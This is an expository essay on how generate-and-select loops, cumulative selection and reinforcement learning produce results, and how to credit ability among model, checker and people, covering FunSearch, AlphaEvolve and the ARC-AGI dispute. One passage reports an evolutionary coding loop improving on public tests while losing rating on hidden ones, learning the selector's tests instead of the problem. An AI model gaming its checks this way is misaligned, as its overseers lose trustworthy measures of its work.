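KataGo can pick a strong move with little search because its network retains the results of millions of earlier games. Retention also makes it harder to count the bits that selection supplies. Choosing one of a million finished candidates supplies at most 20 bits, but a series of small choices, each starting from the result of the last, can supply far more. Such a series can also produce a generator that needs fewer attempts next time.

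### The weasel program

The biologist Richard Dawkins gave the best-known illustration in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). A monkey at a typewriter with 26 capital letters and a space bar has to produce Hamlet's line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, so there are 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, possible strings of that length. Picking out the right one takes 133 bits, and no realistic number of independent attempts is likely to produce it.

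Dawkins then wrote a program that also starts with 28 random characters, but copies them many times with occasional errors and keeps the copy that most resembles the target. That copy becomes the parent of the next generation. On its first run, the program reached the target in 43 generations.

Suppose each generation contains 100 copies. Choosing the best one supplies at most 6.6 bits of information. These bits add up across generations, and the program needs at least about 20 generations to be likely to succeed. In 43 generations it would examine 4,300 phrases and could gain up to 286 bits, while a single choice among 4,300 independent phrases could supply only about 12.

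The example works because the program has a known target and gives partial credit. The selector contains all 133 bits of the target from the start, and the search only copies them into the phrase. Dawkins pointed out that evolution has no such distant goal. Partial credit matters just as much, because if the selector accepted only the complete phrase, all 100 copies would usually fail equally and keeping one would achieve nothing.

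The finished phrase is useful for similar problems. If the target changes to METHINKS IT IS LIKE A CAMEL, with a space at the end to keep the length, 22 of the 28 characters are already right. Specifying the other six takes 29 bits, compared with 133 for the whole phrase. For an unrelated sentence, the phrase would be little better than random letters as a starting point. So a retained result is knowledge about the next problem only to the extent that the two problems share structure. Even then, it would be odd to say that the phrase or the program understands Hamlet.

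### Campbell's hierarchy and Dennett's tower

Campbell's critics objected that people rarely guess blindly. Campbell answered that informed guesses rest on knowledge gained through earlier selection. A chemist who proposes a sensible catalyst on the first try draws on what other chemists learned from catalysts that failed, using eyes and a memory that natural selection shaped.

In the 1960 article, Campbell claimed that all genuine gains in knowledge come from blind variation and selective retention. Vision, memory and reasoning let an animal avoid most of the trials, but he held that these shortcuts are themselves products of earlier selection, and that each contains a less wasteful process of variation and selection. In one of his examples, a ship in fog could find the coast by running into it, or it could use radar. Radar sends out pulses in every direction, regardless of where the coast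 is, and only the pulses that hit something come back.

In *Evolutionary Epistemology* (1974), Campbell arranged such processes in a nested hierarchy of ten levels, from the undirected movement of simple organisms, through habit, instinct, vision and memory, to imitation, language, culture and science. The higher levels rely on stand-ins for slower or riskier tests. For instance, a sweet taste indicates that food is nourishing, so an animal need not risk starvation to find out. A stand-in can fail when circumstances change, as sweetness does with artificial sweeteners.

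The hierarchy weakens the contrast between blind and sighted generators, since a generator that guesses well may do so because of blind trials at a lower level. But it also makes Campbell's claim about all knowledge hard to test, because whenever someone seems to have known an answer in advance, a defender can attribute this to some earlier selection that usually nobody recorded.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a similar structure, the Tower of Generate-and-Test, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). It has four floors:

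- *Darwinian creatures* have fixed, inherited behavior, and selection works by killing those whose behavior fails.
- *Skinnerian creatures* try different actions and repeat the ones that bring a reward.
- *Popperian creatures* first test actions on an inner model of the world, so a bad idea can fail without hurting them.
- *Gregorian creatures* improve this inner testing with tools from their culture, above all words.

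A language model doesn't fit neatly on any one floor. Its training text contains a lot that Gregorian creatures have collected, while training that rewards correct answers resembles learning on the Skinnerian floor.

Dennett later summed up Darwin's discovery as "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compares a termite mound with a church that looks remarkably like it, Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família in Barcelona. No termite has a plan of the mound or a reason for its shape, whereas Gaudí had drawings and could explain and revise them. Dennett thinks comprehension comes in degrees and consists of many competences working together, not of something added to them.

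### Whether understanding is stored selection

If Dennett is right, understanding may just be selection that someone or something did in advance and stored. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained fits this idea well, because its weights store the results of Stockfish's searches.

One objection is that something can store results without understanding them. LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, stores measurements and understands nothing, and termites have inherited the results of millions of years of selection. A defender can reply that understanding requires storing something that also produces answers to new cases. That seems right, but the definition then depends mostly on the ability to handle new cases and very little on the history of selection.

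The history of astronomy provides another objection. In *Terence Tao*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tao describes how Johannes Kepler spent years fitting ideas to Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets. An early theory, that the five Platonic solids fit between the planets' orbits, was off by about 10%. Kepler eventually kept three laws that did fit. The third relates the length of a planet's year to its distance from the Sun, and Kepler had only six planets to support it and no explanation for it. Johann Bode later promoted a rule for the spacing of the planets. Uranus and Ceres fitted this rule when astronomers discovered them, but Neptune did not, and Tao regards the rule as a numerical fluke.

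Kepler's third law and the Titius-Bode law had both survived a comparison with the data, and astronomers had kept both. Before Neptune was discovered, a record of past successes would not have shown which was the fluke. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity gave a reason to trust Kepler's law, because it explained what the length of a planet's year depends on. Selection had left knowledge behind in Kepler's case, but the understanding came later, from Newton.

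Understanding probably does not need a history of selection either. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate could explain Davidson's philosophy as well as he could, although no selection had produced its abilities. It understands the philosophy on an ability-based account, but not on theories in which selection gives mental states their meaning. Davidson himself denied that it would mean anything by its words. This disagreement matters less for actual machines, which have a history. Storing the results of selection is probably how understanding usually arises, not what understanding is, so we still need to find out what a system can do with the stored results.

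### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that applies cumulative selection to computer programs. A person supplies a skeleton program with one function left open, and an evaluator that runs and scores each completed program. The system keeps a database of programs that run correctly. It repeatedly shows a language model two of them, favoring those with high scores, and asks for a new one, which it scores and stores if it runs correctly. The stored programs are divided into groups, called islands, that develop independently. From time to time the system clears the worst islands and restarts them with programs from the better ones. The language model never changes, so the database holds everything the search retains.

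FunSearch's best-known result is a large cap set, a collection of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three points lie on a line. The set has 512 points in eight dimensions, a record at the time, but only 4 of 140 runs found one that large.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered, using a related problem where a perfect solution has 3,003 elements. The full system needed about two million programs to find such a solution.

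| Version | Runs that found a perfect solution |
|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One stored program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| A single island | 0 of 5 |
| No retention (the original prompt every time) | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to distinguish two successes from one, or even from none. But the average size of the best solution also fell, and it fell most when retention or the skeleton was removed. Random edits stalled at least 240 elements short of a perfect solution, even after more than 50 million programs. This was still better than Romera-Paredes and colleagues had expected, and they take it as a sign of how much the skeleton and the evolutionary loop contribute. The language model's knowledge of programming clearly mattered too, since the runs with random edits differed only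 in lacking the model.

The researchers retained some of the knowledge that FunSearch produced. On a smaller version of the problem, three of five runs found a perfect solution, and all three solutions were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of perfect solutions are. The researchers noticed the symmetry by studying the results, recognised that it would be useful elsewhere, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. FunSearch solved the larger problem only with this restriction.

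*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor. AlphaEvolve changes whole files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch changed one function of at most 10 to 20 lines. It stores each program with its scores and output, and its prompts usually contain several earlier programs with their results. The evaluator can run a series of increasingly difficult tests, so that only promising programs reach the compute-intensive ones. Unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve benefits from stronger language models, and it needs thousands of samples rather than millions. If the problems were comparable, this thousandfold reduction would mean that better models and richer prompts had replaced roughly 10 bits of search.

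In its most famous result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found the new method by improving a program that searches for multiplication methods through 15 successive mutations. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%.

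People still have to define what counts as better, which can be hard. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would guide it to valid solutions. As with Ashby's amplifier, much of the understanding went into the selector.

### Comparing these loops with repeated sampling

A loop that makes thousands of attempts should beat a single attempt, but it is less obvious that retention makes it better than the same amount of independent sampling. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a full evolutionary loop did better on average, and with fewer samples, than repeatedly giving a model the original prompt. In *DeltaEvolve* (2026), hiding the scores of earlier programs from the language model made little difference. But performance collapsed when the model was given randomly chosen earlier programs instead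 of the best ones, even with the scores visible. So the selector seems to help mainly by deciding which examples the generator is given.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, are more sceptical. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. The other method, which showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, matched or beat it on six. The success of randomly chosen examples is hard to reconcile with *DeltaEvolve*, although the tasks and systems differ. Gideoni and colleagues could also afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

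Their more important result came from changing the space of candidates. On one problem, AlphaEvolve and all three methods had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem so that the programs searched a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482. As with the elliptic-curve seeds, choosing the right family of candidates mattered more than searching within it.

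The most careful comparison so far is *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026). Every method used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had the same budget of 600,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) for each of 40 programming-contest problems.

| Method | What a new program builds on | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | Nothing | 96 | 1426 |
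| ShinkaEvolve (their own version) | Programs from a large archive | 27 | 1402 |
| Independent refinement | Earlier programs in the same short attempt | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | The same, but many attempts start from the best program so far | 41 | 1542 |

Revising a program using its test results scored 133 points higher than writing new ones. Keeping a large archive did not help, partly because the archived programs filled the prompts and left fewer tokens for new programs. Short-term retention therefore seems more useful than long-term retention, at least with this budget. However, the advantage over independent sampling was clear on this benchmark but not on two others.

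Revision can also provide some evidence of understanding, because fixing a fault usually requires some idea of its cause. When a program failed some of its tests, independent refinement fully repaired it on the next turn 52% of the time. This fell to 36% when the model saw only the total score and the number of valid results, without error messages or individual test results. The model was evidently using those details, although removing them did not clearly lower the final scores.

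Records of complete searches show that little of the retained material matters in the end. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues examined 121 runs of 100 steps each in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). The best program was typically four steps from the starting program in programming contests and six in mathematics. Most of the other steps contributed nothing to it. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, so the loops had stored programs without learning much from their failures.

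A loop with an imperfect selector can also accumulate knowledge of the selector's tests instead of the problem. On one contest problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its score on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while another system gained 1,606 on the hidden tests.

### Training on selected answers

All these loops retain programs but leave the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning with a checker changes the model. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. Someone who then sees the model succeed on its first attempt would count only one attempt, although selection among a huge number of answers during training may have contributed to that success.

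In an idealised version, training would remove all rejected answers and scale up the rest. If an accepted answer y had probability P(y) before training, its new probability would be

P(y) / P(accepted)

An answer the model could never produce would keep a probability of zero. Rare answers are also less likely to be reinforced, because training can reward only what the model happens to write. With eight answers per problem, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of producing anything to reward, and one that succeeds 0.1% of the time has about a 0.8% chance.

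This helps explain why Yue and colleagues found that original models overtake trained ones when both get many attempts. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one training run, the success rate at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts gradually fell. On AIME 2024, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. For two of these problems, the original model already assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's answers. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

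Distillation, in which a model learns from the worked answers of a stronger one, raised the share of problems solved, however many attempts were allowed. This fits Campbell's view, because the student model receives the results of selection that took place elsewhere, much as a child does by imitating an adult.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, give reasons not to generalise from mathematics and programming. They trained models separately on each of the six subjects in Guru, their collection of 92,000 problems. Models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when they trained on other subjects, which suggests that training was bringing out abilities they already had. To improve at logic puzzles, predicting what programs do, and answering questions about tables, they needed training on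 the subject itself, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that they were learning new skills there. The need for such training is only indirect evidence of new skills, but on one kind of logic puzzle, training also increased the share of problems that the models could solve when given many attempts.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the dispute has no general answer, because the effect of training depends on what the model can already do. Qu distinguishes having the individual skills that a solution needs from sometimes producing the whole solution. A simple experiment separates the two. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in this order turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu taught small models to perform each operation almost perfectly, and then used reinforcement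 learning on problems that combined two to four operations. Some models first saw a few worked examples of such combinations. The results for one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, were:

| Worked examples | One attempt, before and after | 64 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

Without any examples, the model could perform both operations but never combined them successfully, so the checker had nothing to reward. A weasel program that gives credit only for the complete phrase has the same problem. With 100 examples, the model succeeded occasionally, and training then greatly increased how many problems it could solve even when allowed 64 attempts. A second model, Gemma-3-1B, also solved none of the test problems before training, but solved 47.6% of them on the first attempt afterward. It had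 solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these rare successes were apparently enough.

The models are tiny and the task is artificial, but the experiment helps explain the dispute. Training mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally, but it can also make it practical for the model to solve problems it almost never solved before. Whether to call that a new ability depends partly on how many attempts count as a fair chance.

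Some of Qu's models had learned the adding operation only from combined problems. After 300 examples, they used it correctly in a few complete solutions but almost never when Qu asked for it alone. They had retained something that worked within complete solutions, without a usable grasp of the operation itself.

### Tao on cleverness and cumulative progress

In December 2025, Tao proposed the term "artificial general cleverness" for what current AI tools achieve. He doubted that they were close to general intelligence. He defined cleverness as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means, such as random trials, brute force or tricks from the training data, especially when strict checks remove the failures. The result can be useful but still disappointing once someone explains how it was produced.

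To tell understanding from cleverness, it is more useful to check whether a solver can use what it found when the problem changes than whether it borrowed its tricks. If Campbell is right, a mathematician's intuition also consists largely of retained results, many of them other people's. In his interview with Patel, Tao complained that AI tools don't build on what they find. He compared them to machines that can jump higher than any person but cannot reach a handhold, stay there and jump again. They either solve a problem or fail, and nothing carries over to a new session. At best, he said, the work might become a tiny part of the next model's training data.

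The tools soon became much more capable, and by July Claude Fable 5 had helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how the model found the map, so this could have been mere cleverness. But AI also helped with the geometric explanation, which applies to other cases, as a clever trick usually would not.

The claim that AI can't build on partial progress now looks too strong, at least within a single session. AlphaProof Nexus compares unfinished proofs and continues from the promising ones, and Xu and colleagues found that revising programs works better than starting afresh. Both approaches have some way of giving partial credit, which Tao had said was missing in mathematics.

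His complaint about forgetting between attempts has held up better. When Xu and colleagues let new attempts start from the best program so far, the average score rose by 41 points, but that could easily have been chance. FlashEvolve also wrote notes for later attempts, which used about half of the advice, but removing the notes did not lower the score. These were short searches with a model that is no longer among the strongest, so longer projects may benefit more from such records.

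In the Jacobian case, progress did accumulate from one project to the next, but largely through people and publications, such as Tao's blog post and Gao's paper.

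## Ability and credit: who or what succeeded

Several people and an AI model contributed to the Jacobian counterexample. To say which of them is good at mathematics, we need to know how much evidence a success provides about the abilities that produced it, and whose abilities those are. Philosophers have worked on both problems, mostly using darts players and archers as examples.

### Whether one success shows an ability

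The British philosopher Anthony Kenny observed in the 1970s that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime and be unable to do it again. In Kenny's view, this player never had the ability to hit the bull. Similarly, he argued, anyone can pick a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack, but nobody can pick a red one on request, or a black one.

*Abilities and Success* (Boylan 2019) describes a conflict over whether success entails ability. After a darts player hits the bull, it seems to follow that they were able to hit it on that throw. Before the throw, "I can't hit the bull on this shot, but I might" sounds incoherent. Both facts suggest that success entails ability. But suppose the board is divided into a million numbered regions, and a bad player who never misses the board throws a dart. The dart will certainly hit one of the regions. If success entails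 ability, there is some tiny region that this player can hit on this throw, which is implausible.

Boylan's solution is that a player can hit a region if some action open to them would settle that they hit it. Before a bad player throws, no available action settles this, so the claim that they can hit the region is neither true nor false. Once the dart has landed there, we talk as if the result had been settled all along, so the claim that the player was able to hit it counts as true. In *Chance, ability, and control*, the philosopher Mandelkern argues from how people judge probabilities that success does entail ability. For example, we might say there is a small chance that a poor player can hit the bull on the next throw. If ability required control, that chance should be zero, because we already know the player has no control.

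This dispute is about ability on one particular occasion. If a solver gets a problem right on attempt 617 of 1,000, Mandelkern would say it was able to solve the problem on that attempt. That doesn't imply it will succeed on attempt 618. People who assess a solver usually want to know its general ability, and one success is weaker evidence of that. In *Does success entail ability?*, Boylan (2022) describes a stranger who runs into the sea with a surfboard and rides a great wave to the shore, but who could still be either one of the world's best surfers or a fool.

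Romy Jaster's book *Agents' Abilities* (2020) gives an account that fits general abilities better. On her view, someone is able to do something if they succeed in a sufficient share of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do it. Because she counts possible situations as well as actual ones, a run of good or bad luck does not settle whether someone has an ability. The context determines what share is sufficient. A baseball player who gets a hit three times in ten is excellent, but a pilot must land safely far more often than that to count as able to land a plane.

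A solver that is right once in 1,000 attempts fails almost any standard for being able to solve a problem in one attempt. But if it has 4,600 attempts and a perfect checker to identify the right answer, it succeeds 99% of the time. That ability belongs to the solver and checker together. Many arguments about what a model "can do" arise because people don't specify the number of attempts or the checker.

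Luck can also mean two things here. Kirley (2022) distinguishes a success that surprises the person from a fluke, which depends on luck in a way that stops it from being intentional. A mathematician who tries a sound method with little hope may be astonished when it works, but that doesn't make the success a fluke. Conversely, nobody is surprised when one of 1,000 attempts in a long search is right, but that attempt may still have been a fluke.

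The 999 failures may involve real abilities too. In *Exercising Abilities*, Carter argues against the view that people exercise an ability only when they succeed. If Carter is right, a proof that goes wrong in its last line can still be an exercise of mathematical ability. We can only find out whether the failures involve such abilities by reading them.

### When a model has a capability

Jaster's account refers to intentions, which a language model may not have. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose an analysis that avoids this problem. On their analysis, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, such as a suitable prompt, its output is reliably correct when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. For convenience, they call producing output best explained in this way "trying", without claiming that the model has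 a will.

The condition about trying is meant to exclude coincidences. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but if the user changes 23 to 24, the model will still answer 57, so it was not adding. Harding and Sharadin therefore suggest testing whether the output changes when the problem changes in a way that matters, and stays the same when only the wording changes. An assessor discards the outputs that fail this test and counts how many of the rest are correct.

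If a model solves a problem in only one of 1,000 outputs, whether it has the ability depends on how many of the other 999 were real attempts. If all of them were, the success rate is 0.1%, and the model does not have the ability under those conditions. If 990 were refusals or answers to a different question, the model succeeded in one of ten real attempts and may just need a better prompt. Harding and Sharadin add that we should be wary of crediting a model with an ability if it attempts only a narrow range of problems.

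Their analysis is harder to apply when there is a selector. They treat the method of sampling from a model as a background condition, so taking 1,000 samples and keeping one that passes a test might seem only to bring out what the model can already do. But they also say that when the software around a model becomes complex enough, it is better to treat the combination as a new model.

This choice matters because of an imaginary model they call UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every piece of text at random. With a perfect checker and unlimited time, UNIFORM would solve every problem whose solution can be written down. Its *selected* answers would even pass the test for trying, but only because the checker would accept a different answer if the problem changed and the same answer if only the wording changed.

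So it makes sense to apply the test to the candidates before selection. UNIFORM then fails at once, because it produces the same mixture of candidates for every problem. A language model passes if its mixture changes with the problem in the right ways, even if very few of the candidates are correct. (An assessor has to compare mixtures and not single answers, because a model's answers can vary even when nobody changes the question.)

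### Who earns the credit

A person can have an ability and still succeed for some other reason. Ernest Sosa makes this point with an archer in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007). A shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows skill, and *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit. Suppose a gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second gust blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because the hit was due to the wind. Sosa thinks knowledge is apt belief. John Greco similarly holds that knowledge is a kind of success through ability. On his view, people deserve credit for a success when their ability is an important enough part of the explanation.

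Now suppose an archer shoots 1,000 arrows and an assistant shows visitors only the best one. If the arrows land evenly all over a target 122 centimetres across, the best will typically be about 1.6 centimetres from the centre. A good archer, who puts half their arrows within six centimetres of the centre, gets that close with only about one shot in twenty. The visitors will think an expert shot the arrow. In Sosa's terms, the shot is accurate but not apt. The assistant's choice may well be apt, though, if it was based on careful measurement.

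A hit that follows many misses can still be partly due to skill. At a very long distance, an excellent archer might hit the target once in 1,000 shots and a beginner once in a million. Skill makes the excellent archer a thousand times more likely to hit, although each hit still requires a lot of luck. On Jaster's account, this archer probably lacks the ability to hit the target at that distance. On Greco's account, the archer can still deserve some credit for a hit, because skill is a large part of the explanation.

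In *Knowing Full Well* (2011), Sosa adds a second level of skill, which is choosing what to attempt. A hunter has to choose which shots to take as well as shoot straight, and a skilful shot can be badly chosen. When a language model produces 1,000 programs and a computer tests them all, the model doesn't use this second skill. A model that could tell which of its programs were likely to work would have some of it.

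Jennifer Lackey objected in 2007 that people often know things without deserving much credit for them. In her example, a visitor arrives at the railway station in Chicago, asks the first adult passer-by for directions to the Sears Tower, and gets excellent ones. The visitor now knows the way, but the passer-by's knowledge of the city explains this much better than anything the visitor did. Lackey presents defenders of the credit view with a dilemma. If the visitor deserves credit, so do people who form true beliefs by luck, and those beliefs aren't knowledge. If the visitor doesn't deserve credit, knowledge doesn't require it.

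Greco replied that several people can share the credit for one success. A footballer who receives a brilliant pass and taps the ball into an empty net deserves some credit for the goal, even if the passer deserves more. But if the same pass bounces into the net off the head of a player who is not paying attention, that player deserves none.

This seems the right way to think about generate-and-select. UNIFORM resembles the player who isn't paying attention, because it produced the solution but not through anything it had learned about the problem. A language model that writes one working program in 1,000 earns some credit if what it learned in training made a working program more likely. The rest of the credit may belong to whoever wrote the tests. The user gets a working program much as the visitor in Lackey's example gets good directions, and may have contributed very little.

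### Block's machine and the whole system

So far the credit has depended on how a solver reached its answer. Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behavior is intelligent also depends on the process that produces it. He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour because its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that would fit into that time. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with the next line. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block thought that it had the intelligence of a toaster and that all the intelligence it showed belonged to its programmers.

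Block's machine is in effect the result of generating candidates, selecting among them and storing every one selected. Its programmers start with everything that anyone could type in an hour and keep the conversations that make sense. Choosing among the strings takes a great deal of intelligence, though producing them takes none, and the machine only stores the choices. Unlike LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, it has no gaps that a question asked within the hour could reveal.

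Nobody could build Block's machine, because its list would have far more entries than there are particles in the visible universe. In practice, an hour of good conversation is therefore strong evidence of some process other than lookup, just as a long formal proof is strong evidence against blind guessing. Block's argument is a practical concern only when the table or search is small enough to be feasible, as with the thousand possible answers to an AIME problem.

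One reply is that Block looked for intelligence in the wrong place. This reply is best known from debates about John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle thought the person did not understand Chinese. Many critics answered that the person is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and notes, does understand it. The distributed systems that Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe allow the same reply about AI. Perhaps the language model and the checker together understand a problem that neither understands alone.

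As it stands, this reply attributes understanding too readily. It implies that someone who opens a bicycle lock by trying every code forms, together with the lock, a system that understands the lock.

One problem is that the lock is both the selector and the thing the system is supposed to understand. Any system that includes the lock also includes its code. If that were enough for understanding, an experimenter and the universe together would understand all of physics. A defender of the whole-system view should therefore leave the target out of the system, which in this case leaves only a person with a list of numbers.

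Even with the target left out, the system might be only a generator and a filter. The whole system should also show the abilities by which we recognise understanding in a person, including solving a changed problem without repeating the entire search. The person with the list can't do this. A system that keeps partial proofs, compares them and adapts them to a related theorem has a much better claim to understanding. If a person has to write new tests every time the problem changes, that person is part of the system, and most of the understanding may be theirs.

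### Swapping the parts

One practical way to divide the credit is to replace one part at a time and see how the results change. Take a verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates, and suppose that the generator makes as many attempts as it likes. With the formula for imperfect verifiers, the highest success rates for four combinations are:

| | Weak verifier (accepts 5% of wrong candidates) | Strong verifier (accepts 0.1%) |
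|---|---|---|
| Weak generator (right 1% of the time) | 15% | 90% |
| Strong generator (right 10% of the time) | 67% | 99% |

Replacing both the weak generator and the weak verifier with strong ones raises success by 84 percentage points. The generator accounts for 51 of those points if it is replaced first, but only 9 if the verifier is replaced first, because success has then already reached 90%. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the generator's contribution with a weak verifier and the second with a strong one.

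In 1953, the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit in such cases. His method averages the gain from adding each contributor over every order in which the contributors could join. Here, the generator gets 30 points and the verifier gets 54. The method treats both parts the same way, and their shares add up to the whole gain.

These shares depend heavily on the number of attempts, even when the generator and verifier stay the same. With a single attempt, the verifier can only accept or reject what it receives, so a better verifier does not raise the success rate, and the generator gets all the credit. With ten attempts, the generator gets 48 of 54 points. The verifier becomes more important only in a long search.

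The shares also depend on what the strong parts replace. If the solver starts with no verifier and submits one of its candidates at random, the same improvement in the generator is worth 9 points, and adding the strong verifier is worth 89.

A swap test therefore measures how much each part contributed to a result under particular conditions. It does not show which parts understand the problem. The strong verifier in this example could be a proof checker, which would still get 54 points even though it applies the rules of logic without grasping why a theorem matters or what would follow if it were false. A part with a small share might understand a lot, for instance if it made the last few problems solvable after a good verifier had done so for the rest.

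### The dispute over Greenblatt's ARC score

These questions arose over a real result in June 2024. The AI researcher François Chollet had designed a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to measure how well a system deals with new problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually three. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Language models did badly. GPT-4o on its own solved 9% of one public set, according to *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on the puzzles. Chollet took this as evidence that language models don't learn anything new while they work on a problem.

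In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) reported solving 50% of a sample of 100 public puzzles with GPT-4o. The model wrote about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle. Greenblatt's software picked the 12 most promising, showed the model their outputs, and asked for about 3,000 revisions. It then kept the programs that gave the right output for every example and submitted their three most common answers for the puzzle's test grid. Submitting only two lowered the score to 48%.

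Greenblatt also measured how much several parts of the method contributed:

| Method | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| All four prompts | 5,120 | 37% |
| All four prompts, with revision | about 8,000 | 50% |

Each doubling of the number of programs added about three points. On this trend, reaching 50% without revision would have taken about 100,000 programs with the best prompt and 1.5 million with the first prompt. More attempts, better prompts and revision could therefore partly substitute for each other, so it is hard to credit the 50% to any one of them.

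Greenblatt argued that the result counted against Chollet. Picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would not solve these puzzles, so GPT-4o's programs must already have been close to correct. If solving the puzzles requires some learning, and picking from a few thousand programs is not learning, then GPT-4o must have learned something from the examples in its prompt. This is another form of the comparison with UNIFORM, and it seems to show that the generator deserves some credit.

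Commenters on Greenblatt's post quoted Chollet as responding that the method was program synthesis, which means searching through possible programs and checking each one. He thought the best way to deal with the huge number of possible programs was to let a language model guide the search, because the model has a fast but inexact intuition about where to look. He therefore regarded the result as a success for the combination of language model and program search. In October 2024, Knoop and Chollet's *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* recommended this approach.

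Chollet and Greenblatt agree about most of what happened, but disagree mainly about which system Chollet's claim covers. Chollet accepts that the model guided the search, and Greenblatt accepts that GPT-4o needed thousands of tries because its overall performance was very weak. Chollet's original claim was about the trained model alone, whereas the model, the Python interpreter, the examples and Greenblatt's software together produced the 50% result. One reply in the comments was that the claim becomes trivial if any use of Python counts as a combination, since human programmers also need a computer to run their code. Another was that the claim is still not trivial, because a model that wrote down the correct grids itself would refute it.

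Greenblatt's comparison with random programs rules out blind guessing, but it does not refute Chollet's view. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet describes language models as storing millions of small programs, which they fetch and apply when a prompt calls for them. A model that fetched stored programs resembling the puzzle would also do far better than chance, without learning anything new.

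The revisions are better evidence against Chollet. They solved about 20% of the puzzles that the first programs had failed, and the model could make them only by using what its own program had just done. It is hard to explain this as the model retrieving a stored answer. This evidence is still limited because the model made about 3,000 revisions per puzzle, and some may have worked by luck.

The low success rate may also come partly from poor background conditions rather than from a failure to find the rule. GPT-4o was very bad at seeing the grids. It misread the colors in large images and often made small errors in its code, such as being off by one cell. Greenblatt spent about six days improving these conditions by writing worked examples by hand and describing the grids in text. One reader thought Greenblatt deserved much more credit than GPT-4o. A counterargument was that much weaker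 models, such as GPT-3, would solve almost nothing with the same software. Both sides were in effect proposing swap tests. The software and the model were each necessary, so the question of which one "really" solved the puzzles has no single answer.

ARC Prize credited a version of Greenblatt's method with a score of 43%, using 2,048 programs per puzzle, but doubted that this was much of a sign of intelligence. People do not write thousands of programs to solve such a puzzle, and a system that needs 100 guesses only appears intelligent. ARC Prize also noted that brute force without any AI could solve at least half of the puzzles, though beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. This brute-force baseline weakens a score of 50% as evidence of understanding more than any argument about GPT-4o does. But a brute-force search usually combines operations that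 a person chose to suit the puzzles, so that person deserves part of the credit for its score.

### Where the benchmark stands now

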